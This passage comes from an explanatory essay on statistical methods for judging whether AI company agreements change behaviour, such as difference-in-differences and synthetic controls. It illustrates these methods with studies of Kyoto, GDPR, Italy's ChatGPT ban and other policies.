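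Early forecasts can't anticipate every surprise. Helm and Sprinz suggest that evaluators could correct earlier emissions projections using the actual growth in population and the economy. The same could work for AI. Before an agreement, experts might forecast that 55% of models will go to outside testers if large customers don't require it, and 65% if they do. Two years later, the evaluator checks which condition came true and uses the matching forecast. This works only if the customers would have made the same demands without the agreement. If they began to insist on outside tests because the agreement had made such tests normal, the right baseline is 55%.

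It is too late to collect such forecasts from before the Accord, but experts could still record what they think the six companies would have done without it. Because the experts already know that the companies signed, their answers would be less useful than forecasts from August 2026, but more useful than answers given in 2028, when everyone will know how the audits turned out.

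## Can countries or companies outside the agreement serve as a comparison?

Companies that don't sign an agreement often face the same incidents, customers and chip shortages as those that do. Their record can therefore help an evaluator estimate how the signatories would have changed without the agreement. In the invented example of outside testing, signatories sent 40% of their models to outside testers before the agreement and 70% two years later. Suppose companies outside the agreement went from 20% to 45% over the same two years.

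| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Outsiders | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

Difference-in-differences is the change among signatories minus the change among outsiders:

(70 − 40) − (45 − 20) = 5 points.

Looking only at the change among signatories would put the agreement's effect at 30 points. Comparing signatories with non-signatories only at the end would put it at 25 points, but the groups already differed by 20 points before anyone signed. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 5 points, because it removes the fixed differences between the groups and anything that raised testing equally in both.

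### Would both groups have changed by the same amount?

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agreement, the signatories' share would have risen by as many points as the outsiders' share did. Adding the outsiders' 25-point rise to the signatories' starting share of 40% gives a no-agreement baseline of 65%. The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here.

The assumption also depends on how growth is measured. The outsiders' share rose by 25 points, which was a 2.25-fold increase. If the signatories' share would also have grown 2.25-fold without the agreement, it would have reached 90%, and the agreement reduced testing by 20 points. Growth can also be measured in odds, the number of tested models for each untested one. The outsiders' odds grew about 3.3-fold, and the same growth would have taken signatories to 69%, which implies that the agreement raised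 testing by about 1 point. The 90% baseline is the least plausible, because growth usually slows as a share approaches 100%. Choosing between points and odds requires some idea of how testing spreads from one company to another.

Evaluators usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the agreement. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but a new influence could still affect one group more than the other. For instance, large customers might start requiring outside tests soon after the signing. If signatories sell mostly to large customers and non-signatories mostly to small ones, testing would rise faster among signatories even without an agreement. With only a few companies, the check can also miss a fairly large difference in past trends.

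The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a way to calculate how much the result depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the agreement. Suppose the comparison gives an effect of 5 points, but in the two years before the agreement, testing rose by 18 points among signatories and 16 among outsiders, a gap of 2 points. If the later gap without the agreement would have been no larger than that, in either direction, the effect is between 3 and 7 points. If it could have been up to twice as large, the effect is between 1 and 9 points. The effect could be zero or negative only if the gap would have been at least 2.5 times as large as the earlier one.

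Rambachan and Roth also describe a version for cases where the gap probably changes smoothly. The evaluator assumes that signatories would have kept gaining 2 points on outsiders, which reduces the estimate to 3. If that gain could have changed by at most 1 point from one period to the next, the effect is between 2 and 4. Sampling error widens all these ranges. The data can't show how large a gap to allow, but readers can see how large it would need to be to change the conclusion.

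### Companies that sign at different times

When companies sign on different dates, the later ones can serve as a comparison for the earlier ones until they sign too. Researchers long estimated the effect in such cases with a two-way fixed-effects regression,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + error.

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for company i in year t, αᵢ is the company's usual level and λₜ is the change that all companies share in that year. Dᵢₜ is 1 once the company has signed and 0 before, so β is meant to be the effect of signing.

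This can go badly wrong if the effect grows over time. Suppose signing raises a company's share by 5 points in the first year and by 15 points in the second, and nothing else changes. Half the companies sign at the start of year 1 and the other half at the start of year 2.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signatories | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Late signatories | 40% | 40% | 45% |

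In year 1, early signatories gain 5 points more than the companies that haven't signed yet, which is the correct estimate of the effect. In year 2, late signatories gain 5 points while early signatories gain 10, so comparing the two groups makes signing appear to reduce testing by 5 points. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of zero, even though the agreement raised testing at every company.

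The mistake comes from using companies already under the agreement as the comparison group. Newer methods, such as one by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, compare each group of signatories only with companies that haven't signed yet. In this example, they would give the correct estimate of 5 points for year 1 but no estimate for year 2, because every company has signed by then. The White House commitments of 2023 have a similar limitation because the second group of companies joined about two months after the first, too short a time to see much change in how companies develop models.

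### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require people to disclose it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) tests whether candidates used less AI once their state's law was in force. The study uses AI detectors to estimate how much of each campaign's text and images came from AI, based on websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. The test is a two-way fixed-effects regression that adjusts for party, funding and other differences.

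Across all offices, the difference was −0.018, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.059 to 0.023. The units are a transformed version of a scale from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). For federal candidates alone, the difference was −0.035, with an interval of −0.064 to −0.005. There was no clear difference for state or municipal candidates.

Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The laws took effect at different times, so the regression could have the bias described above. The study also measured all AI content, including harmless text on a candidate's website, while most of the laws apply only to deceptive content in the 30 to 120 days before an election. The laws could have stopped many deceptive videos without changing the total much.

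Another regression in the same study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It relied less on changes within each state and found about 15% more AI content among candidates in states with bans than in states with no law. Bans are unlikely to have encouraged candidates to use AI. The difference may again reflect selection, if states where campaigns already used more AI were more likely to pass bans.

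### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late that month over privacy concerns. Developers in neighbouring countries could still use it, which made them a natural comparison group. Within three weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France. It concluded that the ban halved Italian developers' output for two working days, after which output recovered.

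That conclusion was based on one measure, the chance that a user released a finished version of some software on a given day. Among users who belonged to an organisation, the chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is half the average of 2.4%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the fall of roughly 10% to 90% of that average. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported eight estimates for those two days, covering four measures and two groups of users, and only this one was statistically significant.

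A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and reached a different conclusion. They used data on over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer of the bug reports and other issues on their projects. On the main measure of quantity, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

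Less experienced Italian users, however, were about 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day during the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise.

In the later study, Italians and the comparison group showed no significant difference in trend over the four days before the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, or before Easter in 2022, and mostly found no effect, as they should. Dropping any one comparison country made little difference. But a local event that week could have affected thousands of the Italian users at once. The calculation treats users as independent, so it probably overstates the precision of the estimates.

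Some Italians also got around the ban. In the first version of the study, web searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Both versions therefore estimate the effect of the ban, which is smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) similarly compares countries with and without access to Change.org's AI writing tool, whether or not people used it. Change.org released the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did in Australia.

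Evaluators of an AI agreement should count every signatory, including those that ignore their promises. Comparing outsiders with only the companies that kept their promises would bring back the selection problem.

A sudden ban makes this kind of comparison easier than an agreement does. Italian developers had almost no time to prepare for the ban and didn't choose to be under it, and researchers could count their output every day. We can learn from the results how quickly people respond to a restriction and find ways around it, but not much about an agreement that companies help to write, join voluntarily and carry out over several years.

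### When conduct changes early

Signatories may change their conduct before an agreement takes effect, and this anticipation can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose they raised the share of models tested by outsiders from 37% to 40% because they expected the agreement. The 40% baseline already includes 3 points of the agreement's effect, so difference-in-differences finds 5 points instead of 8. Companies might also rush out untested models before the agreement begins. If the rush temporarily lowered the share from its usual 43% to 40%, the estimate of 5 points is 3 points too high.

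An evaluator can reduce this bias by measuring the "before" figure at a date when nobody expected the agreement. For the White House Accord, that date would be before September 2026, because laboratory heads were already calling for slower development by then. But an earlier date also brings the summer's hacking incidents into the comparison, and they may have affected the signatories more than other companies.

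A law's effective date can be especially misleading when legislators keep changing it. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law requiring companies to assess the risks of systems used for important decisions. Legislators postponed its main requirements from February 2026 to 30 June, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. In May, the governor signed a narrower replacement that takes effect in January 2027 (Evans, Gage and colleagues, 2026, *Colorado Enacts New Narrower, Less Burdensome AI Law*). Some companies may have spent two years preparing for rules that never came into force. An evaluator who compares Colorado with other states before and after January 2027 would count that preparation as part of the baseline.

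### When outsiders change too

Spillover is an effect of the agreement on those who didn't sign it. If trends would otherwise have been parallel, then

difference-in-differences = effect on signatories − effect on outsiders.

Suppose the agreement made customers expect outside tests from everyone, and this accounts for 3 of the outsiders' 25 points. The outsiders would have risen by 22 points without it, so the effect on signatories is 8 points and the estimate of 5 is too low. Suppose instead that outsiders attracted customers who wanted models quickly, and so tested less than they would have without the agreement. If they would otherwise have risen by 28 points, the effect on signatories is 2 points and the estimate is too high.

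The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how spillover can leave researchers without a comparison group. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps that disappeared each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 when the law took effect, and about a third of all available apps left the store.

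The researchers looked for developers whom the law had not affected, and couldn't find any. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Using those countries as a control group would suggest that the law had little or no effect. But the law could equally have driven out apps everywhere, or something else could have.

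Janßen and colleagues therefore compared apps before and after the law and looked for other signs that the law was responsible. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't (29.7% against 15.6%). One in seven of the German developers surveyed said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The researchers also considered Google's campaigns against apps that violated users' privacy, but concluded that these came too early or too late to explain the sudden rise.

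Critics have argued that Google was also removing old and low-quality apps in 2018, and that Apple's store, which was under the same law, lost far fewer. This is a serious objection to attributing most of the disappearances to the law. Google's removals are a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, which happened in both stores. Each store had been adding roughly 200,000 apps a quarter until mid-2017, and by late 2018 that number had halved. The decline began before the law took effect, probably in part because developers don't want to build apps that will soon cost more to run. A maturing app market could also have contributed, but nobody can tell how much without an unaffected country for comparison.

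Research on investment after the GDPR suggests that the same law could bias comparisons in either direction. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) examines deals between investors and young companies in the EU and the United States. After the law, European investors made fewer deals in both places, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). If the law caused both declines, using European investors' American deals as the comparison would hide part of its effect.

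American investors made fewer deals in Europe and more at home. If some of the money that would have gone to Europe stayed in the United States, comparing the two regions would count it twice, once as Europe's loss and once as growth in the comparison group.

### Are Chinese laboratories a control group for American ones?

If the United States slowed its AI companies and China didn't, Chinese laboratories would be an imperfect comparison because they learn a lot from American ones. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that Chinese laboratories were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

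According to the Institute for Progress, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average gap of about seven months that the research group Epoch AI found between the two countries' public models. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories can also catch up by waiting for training data to become cheaper, reading about techniques that have already worked or stealing secrets.

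If Chinese laboratories follow American work, an agreement that slows American companies would also slow Chinese ones, so comparing the two countries would understate the agreement's effect. Suppose both countries would make 12 months of progress in a year without a slowdown, and an agreement among American companies halves their progress to 6 months. The true effect is −6 months. Suppose also that following American work always puts Chinese laboratories halfway between where they would be on their own and where American ones are. They would then make 9 months of progress, and the comparison would give an effect of −3 months. This estimate depends on how much of the slowdown passes to China.

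| What happens in China | Chinese progress | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 12 months | −6 months |
| Half the slowdown passes through | 9 months | −3 months |
| All of it passes through | 6 months | 0 |
| China speeds up by a quarter of the slowdown | 13.5 months | −7.5 months |

If half the American slowdown spread to Chinese laboratories, the estimate would be only half the agreement's true effect. If Chinese laboratories always stayed the same distance behind, the estimate would be zero, even though the agreement had halved progress in both countries. The bias would probably be smaller at first, because Chinese laboratories would still be learning from models that American companies released before the slowdown.

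An evaluator who knew what share of the effect passed through could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share that didn't. If half passed through, an estimate of −3 months would become −3/0.5 = −6 months. But the correction is very sensitive to that share. If 30% passed through, the effect would be about −4.3 months, and if 70% did, it would be −10 months.

There are several reasons to doubt the ChinaTalk figures. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk estimates that this makes the real American lead about two months longer, or about nine months in total. If the advantage in computing power is still worth 13 months, following American work is worth only about 4. The estimate for distillation also relies on scarce evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It fits the observed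 gap, which is somewhat reassuring, but overestimates of the value of computing power and of distillation could cancel each other out.

Some people argue that Chinese laboratories make up for their lack of chips by finding more efficient methods. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find more such methods. That seems right in general, but American companies use Chinese discoveries too, so a slowdown in either country could affect the other.

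The past may also be a poor guide to how much Chinese laboratories will learn from American ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new protections have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories less. But resellers still give Chinese users access to American models, and hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes. A slowdown could also persuade Beijing to spend more on AI because China would have a better chance of taking the lead, and this would make the agreement's effect look larger than it was.

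I think an American slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories at least somewhat, so a comparison with them would more likely understate the slowdown's effect than overstate it. The model's assumption that half of the slowdown carries over is only a rough guess, because we can't work out how Chinese laboratories' speed would change from an estimate of how far behind they are.

For the White House Accord, Amazon and Microsoft may be a better comparison for some outcomes. Both joined the 2023 commitments but not the Accord, and they work under the same American laws as the signatories. But Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and large customers may expect both companies to have audits that match the Accord's. Chinese laboratories are less likely to copy an American audit, but they have different customers, regulators and chip supplies. In general, the outsiders most similar to the signatories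 are also the most likely to be affected by the agreement.

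## How does a synthetic control work, and what has it shown about treaties?

When no single non-signatory resembles a signatory, a weighted average of several may come closer. A synthetic control is such an average, with weights chosen to match the signatory's record before the agreement. Its record afterwards is used to estimate what would have happened to the signatory without the agreement. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what conflict had cost the Basque economy. In 2010 Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller extended it in a study of California's tobacco control programme.

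### Building the comparison

The evaluator first picks the donor pool, the outsiders that may be included in the average. Abadie and his colleagues left out states that had started large tobacco programmes, because including them would have hidden part of the effect of California's programme. The evaluator must also exclude donors that went through an upheaval of their own, such as a war. The evaluator then looks for weights that bring the average as close as possible to the signatory's past record. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

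Suppose an agreement asks companies to release fewer large models each year. One company signs it, and companies A and B don't.

| Large models released | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 24 |
| Synthetic control (2/3 A + 1/3 B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 match the signatory exactly in all three years. In year 1, for instance, 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 14 = 10. After the agreement the same weights give 2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 24 = 18. The signatory released 15 models, so the estimated effect is 15 − 18 = −3.

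All three companies had been adding two models a year, so either donor alone would have passed a check for parallel trends. But A alone gives an effect of −2, and B alone gives −5. The synthetic control weights the two donors to match the signatory's level, which had always been a third of the way from A's to B's. The method assumes it would have stayed there without the agreement. That is reasonable if B grew faster because it was larger, but not if B grew faster because it had just bought a competitor.

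Evaluators usually also match other characteristics, such as a company's size or a country's income, using figures from before the agreement so that they don't adjust for mediators.

An exact match is weaker evidence when there are many donors and few years. With ten donors, nine of the weights can vary freely, and some mixture will often match three yearly values by luck. A mixture that has followed the signatory through twenty years of booms and recessions is much more believable.

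### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Even a good synthetic control will eventually drift from the signatory. To find out how much drift is normal, evaluators run placebo tests. For each donor, they pretend it signed the agreement, build a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and measure the gap between the two. Since the donors didn't sign, their gaps show how wrong the method can be when there is no effect.

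In the example, donors A and B are each other's only possible synthetic control. A was 6 models below B in each of the first three years and 9 below it afterwards. The gap of 9 is larger than the signatory's gap of 3, but A and B already matched poorly before the agreement, so it would be unfair to compare the two gaps directly. One solution is to divide the gap after the agreement by the typical gap before it, which gives 9/6 = 1.5 for each donor. The signatory had no gap before the agreement, so its ratio is infinite and it ranks first of the three.

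That result is weaker than it sounds. If the agreement had no effect and each company was equally likely to rank first, the signatory would do so one time in three. In general, with J donors there are J + 1 companies to rank, so the smallest possible p-value is

1/(J + 1).

A synthetic control study needs at least 19 donors to reach 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) puts the minimum at 41 for a two-sided test, which allows for unusually large rises as well as falls.

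### The generalised version

The original method handles one signatory at a time. In 2017 Yiqing Xu published a generalised version for agreements with many signatories. It first uses the outsiders' records to estimate a few patterns that they share but feel to different degrees, such as recessions or changes in fuel prices. It then uses each signatory's record before the agreement to estimate how strongly those patterns affect that signatory. Finally, it combines the two to predict the years after the agreement:

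baseline = effect of measured influences + (shared pattern × signatory's sensitivity to it).

If a recession cuts non-signatories' emissions by 4%, and past recessions cut a signatory's emissions one and a half times as much, the signatory's baseline falls by 6%.

The generalised version gives an average effect for all signatories and a confidence interval. But an evaluator can no longer see which donors make up the baseline, so a strange comparison is harder to notice. The baseline is also partly an extrapolation if a signatory's estimated sensitivity falls beyond the range found among outsiders.

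### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Researchers have used both versions on the Kyoto Protocol and reached different answers. Three earlier studies used difference-in-differences and similar methods and found that countries with Kyoto targets emitted 7% to 10% less carbon dioxide than they would have otherwise. But emissions in countries without targets were already rising before 1997, while those in countries with targets were fairly steady. Researchers who assumed parallel trends would have attributed much of that difference to the treaty.

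In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) used synthetic controls to correct for this and found "very little evidence" that the treaty had reduced the major emitters' emissions. Their working paper, *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), gives estimates for 15 Western countries up to 2010. It leaves out eastern Europe because its economy collapsed in the early 1990s. Almer and Winkler built two synthetic versions of each country, one from richer countries without targets and one from US states, which also had none.

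Some of the mixtures are odd. Synthetic Britain is 55% Singapore, with smaller shares of Macao, Albania, the United States and Gabon. When the donors are US states, synthetic Portugal is all Nevada, and synthetic Spain is 93% Nevada and 7% Delaware. An odd mixture can still be a good baseline if it follows the real country closely, and donor states matched better than donor countries for 12 of the 15. But relying on one or two donors is risky. If a large power station closes in Nevada, synthetic Spain's emissions fall, and the real Spain appears to be polluting more by comparison.

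Something like this may have happened in 2006. With US states as donors, 11 of the 14 countries that had ratified by then emitted less than their synthetic versions in 2005, and the average across all 14 was about 3% below. In 2006, 13 of the 14 emitted more, and the average was about 9% above. A change in a few American states seems more likely than a change in 13 countries at once, especially since Nevada and Delaware make up at least 95% of the synthetic version of nine countries. Almer and Winkler repeated the analysis without those two states and again found no lasting reductions.

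The results for US states also include far too many significant increases. Of 128 yearly estimates, 26 are significant increases and one is a significant decrease, while chance alone would produce about six significant results in either direction. By 2010, Norway appears to have been emitting 77% more than it would have without the treaty. The treaty is very unlikely to have caused that difference, so at least some of these baselines are wrong.

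The tests would also have missed a reduction of 7% in most countries. With other countries as donors, the typical mismatch before ratification was more than 7% of base-year emissions for 12 of the 15. Almer and Winkler's check of the method on Poland after the collapse of communism shows how insensitive it can be. With countries as donors, they estimated that Poland's emissions had fallen by 57% of their 1989 level relative to its synthetic version, but the gap was not significant until a year later, when it reached 63%. With US states as donors, the fall was significant in every year.

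In *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used the generalised synthetic control method and found that the treaty had reduced emissions in the countries that ratified it by about 7%. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun said that other researchers had reached different results because they looked at each country separately, and that the treaty only makes sense as a collective effort.

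Averaging across countries could matter because it reduces random error. If each of 15 countries has an independent estimation error of 10 points, the error in their average is 10/√15, or about 2.6 points. An effect of 7 points would then be detectable in the average but not in any one country. However, averaging can't explain the whole disagreement, because Almer and Winkler also averaged their countries and found that emissions were, if anything, higher than the synthetic baseline.

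A third analysis, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, uses the same generalised method as Maamoun but finds no effect, which helps to identify the cause.

| | Almer and Winkler | Maamoun | *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries studied | 15 Western countries, one at a time | Industrialised countries that ratified, as a group | 34 countries with targets, as a group |
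| Outcome | Carbon dioxide | Greenhouse gases | Greenhouse gases |
| Donors | Richer countries without targets, or US states | Similar countries outside the treaty | Countries without targets, except the poorest and the main recipients of Kyoto project money |
| Method | Original | Generalised | Generalised |
| Estimated effect | No lasting reduction | About −7% | −25% or +1%, depending on the adjustments |

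The two figures in the last column come from the same countries and years. Without adjustments, the treaty seems to have cut emissions by 25% of their 1990 level. Adjusting for income per person and democracy, which both strongly predict which countries took on targets, changes the estimate to an increase of 1%. The first figure is probably much too large, because many of the 34 countries are formerly communist and the adjusted model fits the years before the treaty better.

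But the adjusted figure's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 18%. Maamoun's 7% fall is well within that range, so the two results are compatible, and the adjusted figure doesn't show that Kyoto failed. This is true even though one paper is titled "Empirical evidence of a hidden success" and the other has a title about failure.

Most of the disagreement appears to come from the choice of donors and the adjustments for differences between countries. The choice of signatories probably matters too, because the economic collapse of the 1990s affects the results for a group with many eastern European members. The starting date seems to matter less. Almer and Winkler got similar results whether they started the comparison at each country's ratification, in 1997 when governments adopted the treaty, or in 2004 just before it took effect. They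 also found no reduction in emissions per person or per unit of economic output. A smaller difference between the studies is how they count Canada, which withdrew from the treaty. Maamoun treated it as an outsider, and *Collective Reciprocity* treated it as a member.

### Comparing industries inside the same country

The European Union's carbon market avoids some of these difficulties. It began in 2005 as a way to meet the EU's Kyoto commitments, and it makes power stations and large factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It did not cover other parts of the economy, such as transport. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, could therefore use the uncovered industries of 25 countries to build a baseline for the covered ones. Within each country, both groups had the same government and general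 economic conditions.

Between 2008, when the rules became stricter, and 2016, covered industries emitted an estimated 11.5% less than they would have without the market (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 16.9%). That amounts to 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. As a placebo test, Bayer and Aklin applied the method to transport and found no reduction.

The estimated effect becomes clear around 2008, when the financial crisis began. A recession usually hits steel and cement harder than home heating or commuting. Bayer and Aklin adjusted for economic output and for shared patterns like those described above, but records from before 2005 may not show how each industry would respond to such a severe crisis. The uncovered industries were under other climate rules, which would make the estimate too low. If some factories moved abroad, global emissions fell by less than Europe's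 did.

The carbon market also matters to the dispute over Kyoto. If the EU would not have created the market without the treaty, the market is a mediator, and its effect is part of Kyoto's. We would then expect to find a reduction of a few per cent in Europe, which would be too small for Almer and Winkler's tests to detect. Kyoto probably did reduce emissions slightly in the countries that kept to it, but none of these studies can determine by how much.

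### Clearer results for air pollution

Isaksen's estimates are more favourable to treaties. They cover the Helsinki and Sofia protocols, for which Helm and Sprinz had asked experts to supply the baseline, and the 1991 Geneva Protocol on volatile organic compounds, vapours that help to form smog. The donors came from a worldwide emissions database, so they included countries far from Europe, such as Japan and New Zealand.

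| Protocol | Comparison starts in | Average effect | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulphur dioxide) | 1980 | −18% | −22% |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | −13% | −18% |
| Geneva (volatile organic compounds) | 1990 | −13% | −20% |

No single country's result was significant at the 5% level, but all three averages were significant at the 1% level. Isaksen tested the averages by combining the countries' ranks. France's fall in sulphur emissions was the fifth largest when ranked against 42 placebos, or about the 12th percentile, which is unremarkable for one country. But if the Helsinki Protocol had no effect, the 12 countries that ratified it should be spread evenly through the rankings and average near the 50th percentile. Their average was the 29th percentile, about two and a half standard errors lower.

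This calculation treats the 12 countries as independent, but neighbours often aren't, because they buy the same fuels and follow the same European rules. When Isaksen allowed for this, the other two results remained significant, but the Helsinki result was significant only at the 10% level.

The starting date matters much more for Helsinki than for Kyoto. If the comparison starts in 1987, when the protocol took effect, the estimated effect is small and insignificant. Almost all of the 22% gap had appeared by 1985, around the time the protocol opened for signature. Isaksen attributes this to anticipation. European governments had agreed in 1979 to cooperate on air pollution, and the protocol measured cuts from 1980, so they had a reason to start early.

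Selection could produce the same pattern. A country whose emissions had already fallen by 1985 could ratify the protocol with little further effort. Isaksen's treated group includes only countries that ratified, so some may be in it because their emissions fell in the early 1980s. Matching their records from the 1970s doesn't solve this. It would be safer to treat every country that joined the 1979 agreement as part of the group, whether or not it later ratified the protocol. Isaksen acknowledges the alternative explanation but considers 1979 the natural starting point for judging the whole effort.

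Helm and Sprinz's expert estimates are another reason for caution. Both studies found that sulphur emissions had fallen 49% by 1993, though for somewhat different sets of countries. Helm and Sprinz's experts thought emissions would have fallen 41% without the agreements, while emissions in Isaksen's synthetic controls fell only 27%. The estimated effect of the agreements is therefore 8 percentage points in the first study and 22 in the second. The experts knew about national plans that emissions records from the 1970s couldn't reflect, but hindsight may have biased them. The true figure could easily lie between the two.

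Isaksen also explains why an earlier study by Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta found no effect from Helsinki. They gave each country its own trend line to correct for trends that weren't parallel. But a line fitted to the whole record also follows any fall that the treaty caused, so the regression attributed most of that fall to the trend.

### What do reviews of many treaties add?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and found that trade and finance treaties were the exception. For treaties on other subjects, such as the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make a treaty more effective. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deep cooperation needs punishment.

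*Collective Reciprocity* found no effect from Kyoto, but when it applied the same model to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, it found a reduction of about 12% of 1990 emissions. Kigali limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, and restricts trade with countries that don't take part. The result shows that the model can detect a treaty's effect if it is large enough. It is weaker evidence that enforcement works, because replacing one group of chemicals is also much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

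Combining 224 studies reduces random error but not errors that many of them share. If most of the studies use insensitive tests, a review will contain many findings of "no effect" even if the treaties had modest effects. If most don't correct for selection, the review will make the treaties look too effective. The Kyoto studies show that both errors can occur with a single treaty.

### Could it work for AI agreements?

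The White House Accord has six signatories. If an evaluator could find ten similar companies outside it, the smallest possible p-value for any one signatory would be 1/11, or about 9%. Isaksen's approach of combining ranks could in principle give a much smaller p-value for the group, because there are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from sixteen. But this assumes that any six of the sixteen could have signed, when the actual signatories include most of the leading American developers. It also ignores how closely the companies' conduct is linked through shared customers, rivals and incidents.

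Short records are just as serious a problem. Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023 commitments give one figure per company, so there is no earlier record to match. Even three yearly figures would be too few with ten donors, for the reason given above. If the outcome varies widely from year to year, as counts of serious incidents do, the method can't separate a modest effect from noise.

Suitable donors are also scarce. Sixteen companies joined the Seoul commitments at the start, which rules out many of the obvious donors for a study of that agreement, and spillover may rule out some of the rest.

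No average of other companies can match a company that leads the field. Suppose the signatory in the invented example had released 20, 22 and 24 large models before the agreement and 27 after it. No average of A and B could exceed B's releases, which were only 14, 16 and 18. The evaluator would then have to choose a way to adjust for the difference.

| Assumption | Baseline | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
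| The closest average, B alone, is good enough | 24 | +3 |
| The leader would have stayed 6 models ahead of B | 30 | −3 |
| The leader would have grown by the same percentage as B | 32 | −5 |
| Negative weights are allowed (twice B minus A) | 33 | −6 |

The first assumption is clearly wrong, since the leader was already ahead of B. The other three match the past fairly well, and the last matches it exactly, but they produce estimates of the effect that differ by a factor of two. The studies by Isaksen and by Almer and Winkler used the percentage approach, setting each country's emissions to the same value in the base year. That is reasonable for countries with similar economies but less convincing for AI, where a company that is behind can grow quickly by copying what the leader has done.

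A synthetic control is therefore a poor tool for estimating how much an agreement slowed the most advanced developers. It could work better for outcomes that aren't specific to AI. Suppose an agreement commits AI companies to fix known security flaws in their public systems within a week. Hundreds of other software companies have such flaws, and outsiders can often see how long a company takes to fix them. An evaluator could collect several years of weekly records from 99 of these companies and use them as donors, which would allow a p-value as low as 0.01. The donors should include companies that had recently been hacked, since a signatory that had just been hacked would probably fix flaws faster even without the agreement.

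Bayer and Aklin's design might also suit an agreement that covers only models above a certain size. The evaluator could compare a company's testing times for large and small models, before and after signing. Both kinds of model share the same managers and investors, and are affected by the same company incidents. But if the company moved testers from small models to large ones, the comparison would count the same change twice. The company could also trim a model to just below the limit, so the evaluator should sort models by the size the company had planned before it signed, where records exist.

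## What can be done when every important developer signs?

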